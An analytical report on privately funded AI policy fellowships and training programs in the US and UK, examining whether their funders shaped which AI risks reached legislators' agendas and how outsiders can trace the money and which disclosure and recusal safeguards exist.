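Kupor came to OPM from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. In *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026), he said he wouldn't dismiss the risk of conflicts of interest, but that government too often lets a small risk outweigh a large benefit. He would accept "some modicum of risk" if OPM could contain it, and said OPM would not put a former company employee in a position to make a purchasing decision.

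That safeguard is useful but comes late, because an engineer who designs a system around one company's chips may have effectively decided what to buy before a purchasing officer is involved. On this point the government is more lenient than AAAS, which made its Senate fellows resign from their companies.

In August 2026 the watchdog group CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate Kupor's shares in Robinhood, a trading app and one of the first Tech Force partners. He had reported selling at least $1.7 million of the stock in June, according to *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*. The complaint raises a fair question about how OPM chose its partners, but it isn't a finding that he broke the law, and the program probably had little effect on Robinhood's share price.

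Most of the 500 recruits seem to have been hired in the ordinary way, without a company job to go back to. Their conflict of interest is more likely to come from hoping to get one. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for fellows to stay in government. If it passed, they would have less reason to please the companies.

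### A British fellowship that Meta pays for

A government-run program can be privately funded, as Britain's Open-Source AI Fellowship is. Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, to place AI experts in government for a year from January 2026. According to the UK government's *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, the fellows would join its Incubator for AI and build tools for purposes such as translating sensitive documents and speeding up planning decisions.

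The fellowship uses open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The government gave Meta's Llama as its example. Meta (2025) argued that such models would free Britain from "closed systems from overseas companies". Meta is also an overseas company, and the argument favors its models over competitors' closed ones.

The argument for open models is also reasonable. A department can run one on its own computers, which helps keep secret documents secret, and can switch to another company's model later. But people who worry about catastrophic misuse often consider open models dangerous, because nobody can recall one after its release and users can remove its safeguards. A fellowship built around open models treats dependence on suppliers as the more pressing problem. It can pass on that priority without arguing for it, because officials will get used to working with these models.

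The British government still seems to have a lot of say over the work. Its departments identify the problems, and the government said one project would use images and videos to help local councils decide which infrastructure to repair first. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta* describes this project as fitting the Labour government's plans to make public services more efficient. Meta's influence is easier to see in the choice of technology than in the choice of problems.

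### Permanent experts in Congress

Legislators could instead hire their own experts. Representative Nathaniel Moran is looking for an AI fellow with a background in AI, policy research or national security to join his personal staff for the Congress that starts in January 2027. Irwin doesn't say who will pay the salary, and a "fellow" could have an outside sponsor.

Moran introduced his AI incident-reporting bill months before he advertised the job, so his concern about catastrophic risk did not come from the new fellow. He is now considering a Democratic proposal that combines parts of his bill with parts of the bill on shutting models down.

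Placing one expert in one office is a small change, and that expert will answer only to Moran. Committee staff can serve more members and do longer investigations. Lenhart argues that thin staffing has left Congress with "investigations" that amount to a letter, a press release and a hearing designed for social media. Thin staffing also leaves more of the drafting to lobbyists.

House committees would need 777 more staff than they had in 2023 to return to their 1994 size. That is fewer people than the Tech Force aimed to hire for its first cohort, although the committee staff would cover every subject, not just technology. The obstacle is probably more political than financial. Lenhart notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to become Speaker in January, left staffing off his list of priorities.

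More expert staff could help members write better bills, but that wouldn't guarantee that Congress would pass them. Lenhart's examples of good staff work include the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill that never became law.

Max Moran proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, whose reports could inform every member of Congress, whichever party hired the committee staff. The office's past reports covered subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress would mainly have to fund it again.

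### Whose framing prevails

Publicly paid experts have points of view too. Congress created professional committee staff in 1946 and told committees to hire them without regard to party. By 1970 it was reserving some of the jobs for the minority party, and today the majority party fills most of them. After their victory in November 2026, Democrats will choose most of the House's committee experts. If Democrats care more than Republicans about discrimination or privacy, the experts they hire probably will too.

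Public programs also depend on political support. The Trump administration closed 18F, GSA's team of technology consultants, and made the US Digital Service the home of its cost-cutting project, the Department of Government Efficiency. Private foundations can keep funding a fellowship through a change of government, which can help experts stay long enough to be useful.

The AI course that Microsoft and Google.org support mostly teaches adoption, and the Tech Force and the British fellowship have much the same emphasis. Governments have their own reasons to want cheaper and faster services, so a course paid for entirely by taxpayers might not have been very different. This complicates the case against company-funded training, because the course's emphasis may not be due to its sponsors' influence.

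The companies may have helped shape what those governments want. Technology executives have lobbied Trump directly and donated to his projects, according to NOTUS. If their influence led to the emphasis on adoption, paying the fellows from public funds would do little to change it.

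## Have these programs changed which AI risks reach the policy agenda?

The programs have probably changed what a few offices worked on, but there is little evidence that they changed the wider agenda. They were also promoting different things:

| Program | Who pays | Format | Participants | Main framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Technology companies, later also foundations | Membership organization | Companies, nonprofits, academics | Present harms |
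| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | Founder philanthropy and other foundations | Grants, some forums and training | Researchers, advocacy groups, some officials | Present harms |
| AAAS AI fellowship, 2023–24 | Five AI companies (about 35%), foundations, nonprofits, individuals | A year in a Senate office | Six people with AI expertise | Present harms, judging by two fellows |
| AI Government Leadership Program | Microsoft and Google.org | Six sessions over four months | Senior officials | Adoption |
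| Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group | Future of Privacy Forum, mostly company-funded | Meetings | More than 200 state lawmakers | Present harms |
| ITI Institute's Austin trip | A nonprofit tied to a trade association | Three days of visits | Ten congressional aides | Competition |
| Horizon | Founder philanthropy and undisclosed donors | Placement of a year or two | People who know emerging technology | Catastrophic risks, according to critics; none, according to Horizon |
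| TechCongress | Donors that include Horizon | Placement in Congress | Technologists | Varies with the office |
| US Tech Force | Taxpayers, with help from companies | Two years in an agency | About 500 engineers so far | Adoption and competition |
| Open-Source AI Fellowship (UK) | Meta | A year in government | AI engineers | Adoption |

Company money went to programs with three different framings. Only one program is closely associated with catastrophic risks, and it denies promoting them.

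### From funder to program

The link between funders' interests and the programs they sponsor has the best evidence, because funders leave records. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that its fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The companies on the Austin trip gave presentations on what they knew and sold.

The records mostly show funders choosing which programs exist, with much less evidence on whether funders control what happens inside them. The AI Government Leadership Program advertises the same three aims now as it did when the Ford Foundation was one of its funders.

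A network study could go further by listing every grant, board seat and job that connects funders to AI policy experts, then checking whether experts who share a funder make the same recommendations. Bordelon traced many such ties around Open Philanthropy, but reporting on one network can't show how it compares with others.

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history by Campos and Schiff, also covers one network. They describe a movement with close ties to its major donors and an unusually strong shared culture. Two small organizations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, popularized ideas such as "alignment" that later reached government. Donors helped sustain those ideas for years when few officials were interested.

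Campos and Schiff also write that the rival AI ethics movement had "unusual success" in getting policy attention, with large sections on ethics in most government documents about AI. The movement concerned with extreme risks became mainstream only in the 2020s, after generative AI became popular. Donors had been funding its work long before then, so their money alone was not enough to make it mainstream.

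### From program to participant

The evidence is weakest on whether these programs change how participants view AI risks. The AI programs report how many people took part and how satisfied they were, but not whether anyone's views changed. The study of the judges' economics course shows that such a change is possible, but no one has similarly tested any AI program in the table.

Some evidence comes from the general public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people five headlines and short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Afterward, they rated AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who had seen no headlines did.

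If a few headlines can do that, ten weeks of Horizon's training might do more. But a fellow has usually thought about AI for years and may already have firm opinions. Also, the experiment measured opinions right after people read the headlines, and an impression could fade over a year in Congress.

### From participant to office

The evidence on this question is better but consists mostly of single cases. Kiri Wagstaff drafted a bill on AI literacy that Senator Kelly introduced. A grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative paid for a policy counsel who worked on local bans on face surveillance in Massachusetts. The Washington Examiner found that Horizon fellows have worked on export controls.

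In each case, the office or organization may have wanted the work done anyway, as the party split among TechCongress's fellows suggests.

An experiment gives some idea of what state legislative offices respond to. Researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 offices about AI policy, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and some only described the organization. The researchers' summary for LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), reports that arguments about economic competitiveness and ethical harm were equally engaging to offices in both parties.

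Offices equally open to two framings might adopt whichever reaches them first or most often. That would give a sponsor some power, since its fellow is in the office every day. But engaging with an email takes much less commitment than introducing a bill, and the experiment did not compare a message about catastrophe with one about discrimination.

### What policy documents discuss

The last step is to test whether program participants in office change the policy agenda, which requires a way to measure it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked for 24 kinds of risk in 684 federal AI documents dated from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. These included laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers.

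*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) applies the same list of risks to reports by AI committees in 18 states. These committees study AI for a legislature or governor, and most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it (of 684) | State reports that mention it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security flaws | 332 (49%) | 3 (17%) |
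| Competitive dynamics | 251 (37%) | 1 (6%) |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 8 (44%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 3 (17%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 11 (61%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 0 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 8 (44%) |

(The state counts are worked out from published percentages. For mass harm, the paper's table gives 16% and its text 13%, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%.)

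The security of AI systems is the most common federal risk in the table, but it is not the main framing of any program listed above. AI pursuing its own goals, the risk closest to the concerns of Horizon's first funder, is near the bottom. If Horizon's fellows were trying to put loss of control at the top of the federal agenda, they had made little progress by January 2026. Mass harm ranks higher, but many people in national security worry about weapons and cyberattacks independently of any fellowship.

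In the list the researchers used, "competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, which is not quite the same as the competition framing. A document that only calls for America to beat China is about competition but not about this risk.

The multistate working group may have led state committees to emphasize discrimination, or it may have been following their interests. Industry was also well represented in the committees' discussions. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Industry's presence evidently did not keep discrimination out of the reports, though it may have influenced what the committees recommended doing about it.

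The two columns are only roughly comparable. Hung and colleagues used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the documents, after comparing several models with human experts on six documents. Migineishvili and colleagues had one researcher match the risks and counted any mention, however brief. The federal collection also leaves out most general laws. Existing civil rights law covers some discrimination by AI, so a low count for discrimination doesn't necessarily mean the risk is neglected.

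A bigger problem for this question is that the federal figures combine six years, so they can't show whether mentions of catastrophe rose after Horizon began in 2022. They also give a law the same weight as a bill that nobody voted on. The collection ends before the incidents of 2026, Moran's bills, and the draft by Obernolte and Trahan.

Sorting documents by framing is difficult. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scored 91 policies by how closely their language matched five goals. The 20 policies chosen as examples of safety and security averaged 53.3 out of 100 on that goal and 54.7 on national security. Many also scored substantially on civil rights. The method exaggerates this overlap because its scores tend to fall in a narrow range, but a bill about testing AI for cyberattacks does belong under both safety and national security, and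 a sponsor of either framing could claim it as a success.

### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

Hearings show which risks legislators discuss in public and whom they ask about them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed about 15 hours of recorded testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted short passages into themes and looked for ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators then repeated.

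Three ideas stood out: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values. For example, Nvidia's chief scientist told the subcommittee that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", an image Senator Cory Booker had used in an earlier hearing.

The dates of those two remarks show how hard it is to trace influence this way. Booker spoke at the first hearing and the Nvidia scientist at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the phrase, which is a cliché, from that testimony. Leach makes a more convincing case about promised benefits, because senators repeated the industry's hopes about curing cancer and stopping climate change but left out some of its caveats.

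Only Leach coded the passages, and the paper gives examples of each theme but doesn't count how often it came up. The witness numbers are also inconsistent. Leach writes that 21 people testified, but also that industry made up "ten of sixteen participants". The appendix labels Yoshua Bengio as partly "Tech Industry", even though he is a university researcher who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development.

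Catastrophic risk came up readily at these hearings. The three witnesses at the second hearing were Bengio; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the same letter; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away, but he did not expect a pause.

By October 2023 Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow, who could have suggested witnesses or drafted questions. Leach studied only what people said at the hearing, so the paper can't show whether the fellow did. In any case, Blumenthal didn't need a fellow to learn that some experts fear a catastrophe, because he could call Bengio and Amodei as witnesses.

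### Evidence in comments to regulators

Companies can also supply evidence directly by commenting on federal agencies' proposals. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from 10 agencies. They used an AI model to find the sources each comment cited.

Companies' comments to regulators cited less than those of any other kind of organization, the opposite of what would be expected if companies were overwhelming regulators with research. At the same length, comments from civil society groups had about 2.3 times as many citations as those from businesses, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many, and comments from trade associations, which often speak for businesses, had about 1.7 times as many.

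A few organizations seem to promote their own work heavily. Of 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of citations to a commenter's own material. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so the practice isn't mainly corporate.

These results are evidence against one way industry might dominate AI rules, but they reveal little about agenda-setting, because agencies decide what to ask before anyone comments. Tran and colleagues also did not measure which risks the comments raised or whether regulators acted on them. A company that has already persuaded officials in a meeting, or has paid for their training, may not need to submit a comment with many citations.

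### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was causing harm today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee similarly thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

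*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. This requires that investment grew, that the talk caused the growth, and that the growth distracted people. The second step is doubtful because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

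Hoes and Gilardi directly tested whether talk of AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate ones. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Different groups read headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and a control group read none.

Reading about existential risks did not consistently make people less worried about immediate ones. In the first experiment, it made them rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The second experiment found one sign that it distracted people from immediate harms, whose impact they rated 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In all groups, people thought AI was more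 likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make people worry less about another. Survey participants can give every risk a high rating, but legislators have limited time, and a subcommittee that can hold only six hearings has to leave some risks out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

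The documents give little sign that catastrophic risks had displaced present harms by early 2026. The state reports often mentioned discrimination but never mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. Federal documents mentioned discrimination more than twice as often as they mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The Senate subcommittee spent two of its six hearings on journalism and election deepfakes.

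Promised benefits may have drawn more attention away from present harms than catastrophic risks did. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly the state reports covered benefits and risks in nine areas, with a maximum of 36 points for each. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. The reports mentioned no risks to agriculture. Leach noticed the same imbalance in the Senate. This pattern is consistent with the influence of courses and trips that promoted adoption, although politicians liked announcing benefits before these programs existed.

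Crowding out could also happen through bargaining. The Obernolte–Trahan draft paired duties on catastrophic risk with limits on state AI laws. Everyone involved could have cared about present harms and still traded away some of the protection against them, which a survey of opinions would not detect.

### Other explanations

AI improved enormously over this period, which led to several important moments in the debate. The Senate hearings began about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lori Trahan said she came to support a federal bill because of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), Representative Don Beyer cited AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's worries when he explained in 2024 why Congress couldn't ignore the possible end of humanity.

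The same paper quotes the Senate's 2024 AI roadmap, in which Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young called for an analysis of how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. At least three of those senators had hosted Horizon fellows, so the call for an analysis is one of the better possible examples of a fellowship's influence. However, the senators had also just heard from experts at the AI Insight Forums.

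By the fall of 2026, the events were even harder to separate. House members sent their letter about "warning shots" in September, after the OpenAI hacking incident and in the same month that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew public attention to the risk of extinction. A similar letter might well have appeared without any foundation-funded fellows. Moran's incident-reporting bill came before both events, so neither explains it.

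Elections also change the agenda. The Trump administration started dismantling Biden's AI policies soon after taking office and treated them as barriers to innovation. Horizon was placing fellows in Washington under both presidents, so its work can't explain the sharp change in federal policy, though its former fellows may have affected the details.

CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize* (2025) reported that state lawmakers' agendas also follow local constituents and national politicians, with politically engaged partisans having more influence. AI policy looked bipartisan at first, but that may not last. *How new issues become polarized* examines how partisanship develops, using a survey of 129 state legislators and several debates over state AI laws. If the parties settle into fixed positions, fellows will find it harder to change them.

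Companies also lobby openly for the framings used in the programs they fund. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes their submissions to the federal government. OpenAI warned that state rules could weaken the economy and national security, Google asked the government to preempt state laws on the most advanced models, and Anthropic urged it to remove barriers to rapid deployment. An aide who returned from Austin worried about competition with China would have heard the same argument from lobbyists.

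But the companies don't agree on everything. In the 2026 midterm campaign, Anthropic funded a group that backed candidates who wanted AI safeguards. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a rival group that opposed having many separate state rules. A test of whether "industry" got its preferred framing would have to specify which part of the industry and which issue.

### A study that could settle it

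The most promising test would compare offices that got an AI fellow with offices that wanted the same fellow and nearly got them, because these offices are relatively similar. Comparing offices that got a fellow with all other offices would be misleading, because an office that asks for an AI fellow is already interested in AI.

Researchers would record each office's bills, letters, amendments and hearing questions on AI from a year or two before the fellowship to a year or two after it. People who didn't know which offices had fellows would sort these by framing, and could give a bill more than one. For each framing, researchers could use the same difference-in-differences method as the study of judges, with the offices that just missed getting a fellow as the comparison group.

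The main weakness of this comparison is that fellows usually choose between offers. A fellow who fears an AI catastrophe may choose a senator who already shares that fear, and the senator's existing views would then look like the fellow's influence. A program could fix this by asking fellows and offices to rank each other, then choosing randomly between matches that are about equally good.

Random assignment has been used in a legislature before. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, Zelizer (2018) randomly chose which state legislators would receive research about pending bills.

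The study would also need to compare sponsors. If offices with fellows do more work on every kind of AI issue, that shows only that having an expert helps. To test whether the funder matters, researchers could take offices that wanted a fellow from either Horizon or TechCongress and check whether those that got a Horizon fellow shifted more toward catastrophic risks.

Numbers are the biggest obstacle. Suppose that 30% of the offices that just missed take some action on catastrophic risk, and that a fellow raises this to 45%. (These figures are invented.) For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about:

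*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 160 offices*

Horizon had placed only 15 fellows in congressional offices by late 2025. If a fellow doubled the share from 30% to 60%, a study would need about 40 offices in each group to detect the effect. A study in Congress could therefore detect a very large effect after several years, but would probably miss a moderate one. State legislatures have thousands of offices, so a program that placed fellows there could get an answer sooner.

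Offices also influence each other. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, when legislators join a new committee, the colleagues who usually cosponsor bills with them start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. If a fellow persuades one senator, and that senator persuades a colleague whose office narrowly missed getting a fellow, both offices will change and the study will underestimate the fellow's effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing pairs of offices that rarely work together.

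The study would need records that only the programs have, including which offices asked for a fellow, which offers each fellow received, and what the fellows believed when they applied. Horizon and AAAS could start keeping these records in a common format with their next cohorts. They would have a good reason to share the records with researchers if they are confident that their donors don't influence what Congress works on.

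## How can outsiders trace the money, and which safeguards exist?

Horizon and AAAS don't have to share those records with anyone. For now, outsiders depend on tax returns, ethics filings and whatever the programs choose to publish. These sources usually show which organization paid a fellow, but they are much less useful for tracing where that organization got its money. Some appear only after the fellow has left.

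### Tax returns and grant databases

Most American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, which lists their larger grants to other US organizations. They also report their biggest donors to the tax authorities, but the public version leaves out the names. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, have to publish their donors as well as their grants.

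Companies' tax returns are confidential. If Microsoft gives money directly to AAAS, the gift doesn't have to appear in any public filing. A founder's foundation is therefore often easier to trace than the founder's company, unless the money goes through a donor-advised fund.

The returns also take a long time to appear. A charity whose accounting year ends in December can file as late as the following November, so a grant made in January 2023 might not become public until November 2024.

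Some foundations also post their grants in online databases. The Ford Foundation's entry for the AI leadership course gives the recipient, the amount, the dates and a sentence on the grant's purpose. Outsiders know from that sentence that Ford expected the course to cover risks. The entry doesn't show what the course taught or who took it.

### Travel filings, donor pages and biographies

Travel filings are the most detailed of these records. House aides need the Ethics Committee's approval before a privately paid trip. Afterward they have 15 days to file a disclosure form with the sponsor's paperwork attached, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Highlights Overview Booklet 2023* (2023). The Senate also requires advance written approval, under its Ethics Committee's *Regulations and Guidelines*. Such filings made it possible to reconstruct the Austin trip almost hour by hour.

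Even a 15-day filing deadline can be too late. The draft AI bill came out on June 4, 2026, only days after the aides returned from Austin, so their filings weren't due until after it was public. The filings also list the sponsor but not necessarily the sponsor's donors. A trade association's nonprofit can report that it alone paid for a trip, regardless of who funds the nonprofit.

House staff may never ask for a trip or tell a sponsor what to put on the agenda, according to the House Ethics Committee's *2026 Highlights* (2026). This presumably stops aides from asking for free holidays, but it also leaves the agenda to the sponsor. An aide could not, for example, have asked the institute to invite an opponent of preemption to speak in Austin.

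Programs' donor pages vary a lot. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had one technology fellow "presented by" Google and another "presented by" Facebook in 2023. Zach Graves, who ran the Foundation for American Innovation, called these "corporate NASCAR-style logos" almost certainly unethical. But the labels showed the public which company was associated with each fellow. A program that pools its donations can avoid that embarrassment by disclosing less.

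Fellows' biographies can fill some gaps, since they often list past employers and later jobs. *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, by the watchdog POGO, identified one Senate fellow only through his LinkedIn page and his sponsor's list of former fellows. The senator's office had never filed the required forms. But biographies are voluntary, and few name the sponsor's donors.

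### Senate forms and the missing House list

Supervising senators must report any outside-paid fellow who works in the Senate at least eight hours a week for more than four weeks in a year, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). They must file the first report within a week of the fellow passing the four-week mark. The report includes the fellow's sponsor, pay and weekly hours.

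In April 2016, POGO reviewed all 2,014 fellowship forms then on file. About 27% left out who was paying the fellow, and about 24% left out how much. Anyone who wanted to see the forms had to visit a Senate office during business hours. Compliance may have improved in the decade since, but the 2016 count understated the problem because it couldn't include forms that were never filed.

A complete form can also mislead. In the 1990s, one fellow's paperwork listed his employer as the governing board of the University of California, but he had come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab that the university managed.

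The House still has no public list of fellows or their sponsors, according to AGI's *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026). (AGI here is an organization that proposes reforms to Congress, not artificial general intelligence.) Fellows don't appear in the House's published spending records either, because the House doesn't pay them. The Congressional Research Service has compiled a partial list but keeps it private.

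AGI wants the House to publish a searchable database. Fellows and their offices would have to report the sponsor, where the fellowship's money comes from, and whether the funder tries to influence federal policy. The funding source matters most because the Senate's form doesn't cover it.

The Project On Government Oversight argued in 2016 that the House already accepted the principle of disclosure, because its rules required members and staff to report privately paid travel and negotiations for future private jobs. It is hard to see why a privately paid three-day trip to Texas should require more disclosure than a privately funded fellow's year in a member's office.

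### From Moskovitz to a Senate office

Outsiders can use these records to trace some of the money behind the AI fellows whom AAAS placed in 2023, from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, through Horizon and AAAS to the Senate.

| Transfer | What outsiders can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures to Horizon | $11.8 million in 2022–24, out of $30.1 million in grants to Horizon | Who gave the 59% that came through donor-advised funds |
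| Horizon to AAAS | $150,000 toward the AI fellowship | Which of Horizon's donors supplied it |
| AI companies to AAAS | Five names and a combined share of about 35% | How much each company gave |
| AAAS to Senate offices | The six fellows, and their pay if the offices filed the forms | AAAS's donors, which the Senate form doesn't ask about |

Good Ventures' grants are the easiest part to find, because they appear in tax filings. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Bordelon that the $150,000 for AAAS came from "leftover general funds". Dollars in a general fund don't belong to any particular donor, so it is impossible to say whose money it was, and any division among donors is only an accounting convention. If the $150,000 had the same mix of donors as Horizon's grants for 2022 to 2024, Good Ventures supplied about $59,000 of it. If the donor-advised money was also Moskovitz and Tuna's,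 their share would be about $147,000.

AAAS then put the money into another pool. It told Bordelon that the five companies' combined share was 35%, but it didn't give a total. If the program cost $1 million (an invented figure), Horizon's 15% would have been $150,000, and the companies would have paid an average of $70,000 each. But one company could have paid $300,000 and the other four $50,000 between them, and the public would still see only the 35%.

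At the last step, the Senate's form should show that AAAS paid the fellow. Senators Heinrich and Rounds each had one fellow from AAAS and another from Horizon. Someone reading either office's forms would see two separate sponsors but could not tell from them that one had helped pay for the other's program.

Disclosures can also arrive late. The Senate's first forms were due about five weeks after the fellows started work. Bordelon's article appeared on December 3. If Horizon uses the calendar year for its accounting, its tax return showing the grant to AAAS could have arrived as late as November 2024, after the fellows' year in the Senate was over. The public learned about this chain in time only because a reporter asked and Horizon and AAAS answered.

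### Undisclosed company ties in policy research

Fellows and committee staff also rely on published research, and on its authors to disclose their interests. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined an article by 17 AI researchers that urged governments to demand strong evidence before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't mention. One was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded technology companies that AI rules might affect.

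In October 2024, the article gained a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", but it still didn't name them. Casper and colleagues were arguing against the article, so they had a reason to look for faults in it. A company job also doesn't make someone's argument wrong. Many of these jobs were probably easy to find online, but a Senate aide with an hour to read a paper is unlikely to look up 17 people.

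Outsiders can also look for company money in papers' acknowledgments. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses funding statements to classify 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. About 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 reported industry funding. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

About 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those that listed no funding. Companies may fund researchers who were already doing well, or give them better computers, so these figures don't show that company money made the papers more influential.

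Gnewuch and Ruas treat their count as a minimum, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders. Their data end in 2022 and mostly cover technical work. They didn't test whether funded papers were more favorable to industry. Also counting authors' past and present jobs, as Abdalla and Abdalla did for professors, would probably reveal more industry involvement.

### How a donor can influence research without giving instructions

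*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that disclosure alone can't solve, called "industrial selection". A company can look for researchers whose honest views already suit it and fund them without interfering in their work. The money helps them publish and win promotions, and after some years their views look more common among experts than they otherwise would.

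They cite similar patterns in other fields. For example, reviews by researchers with soda industry funding were much more likely than other reviews to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. They think the safeguards in technology research are too weak and want publishers, funders, scientists and governments to strengthen them.

The same process could happen with fellowships. A rule that stops donors from choosing fellows doesn't stop them from choosing which programs to fund. A donor who worries about catastrophe can fund a program that attracts applicants with the same worry, and a company that wants agencies to buy more AI can fund a course on adopting it.

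### What each safeguard blocks

| Safeguard | The influence it can block | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Funding firewall | Donors choosing the fellows or their offices | The program's subject, and fellows' hopes of a job with a donor |
| Pooled donations | One donor's hold over a particular fellow | Interests that the donors share |
| Refusing corporate money | Companies choosing the subject by paying for it | Founders, foundations and later jobs in industry |
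| Recusal | Fellows drafting bills that affect their funder | The program's subject, selection, curriculum and lasting contacts |
| Public disclosure | Nothing directly, though it lets officials discount the advice | All of the steps |

AAAS had both a firewall and pooled funding. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI all told Bordelon that they had no part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. This may well be true, but the firewall could not affect the most important choice, which was to create a fellowship on AI in the first place. AAAS rarely runs fellowships on a single issue, and the idea for this one came from Craig Mundie, who has ties to Microsoft and OpenAI.

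Pooling works best when donors want different things. If an oil company and an environmental group both pay for an energy fellow, the fellow can't easily please both. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia compete and might disagree about export controls or open models. But all five would probably prefer light regulation to strict, so pooling their money offers little protection on that question. Pooling also makes the money harder to trace, as the example above shows.

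TechCongress went further and stopped taking corporate money. Its first funder was LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman. By late 2023 it had been an independent nonprofit for two years, with money from foundations such as Knight and Ford. Refusing corporate money does not necessarily exclude money from company founders. Horizon, which is funded largely by a founder's foundation, has also given to TechCongress's foundation.

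TechCongress recruits people with a general interest in technology policy, a less obvious safeguard that may be more valuable. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that it is "a red flag" when applicants want to work only on AI or only on crypto. This preference makes it harder for a donor to buy attention for one subject, and none of the safeguards in the table does that as directly. The drawback is that an office writing an AI bill may get someone who knows less about AI.

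### Recusal under House and Senate rules

According to the House Ethics Committee, a House commission concluded in 1977 that it was improper for private companies or individuals to pay for the House's official business, and called for a "wall" between official and private money. Fellowships are an exception, so they come with conditions.

The House keeps fellows away from work that benefits their sponsor. It also bars members and staff from raising money for programs that place fellows in their own offices. Members can still choose which fellows to accept. The program must be separate from the office, and its sponsor should be willing to confirm the sponsorship in writing.

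The House Ethics Committee tells paid fellows to follow the same conduct rules as employees, but concedes that the House technically can't enforce those rules against people it doesn't employ. It recommends that offices ask fellows to agree to behave properly, and any real consequences would fall on the member.

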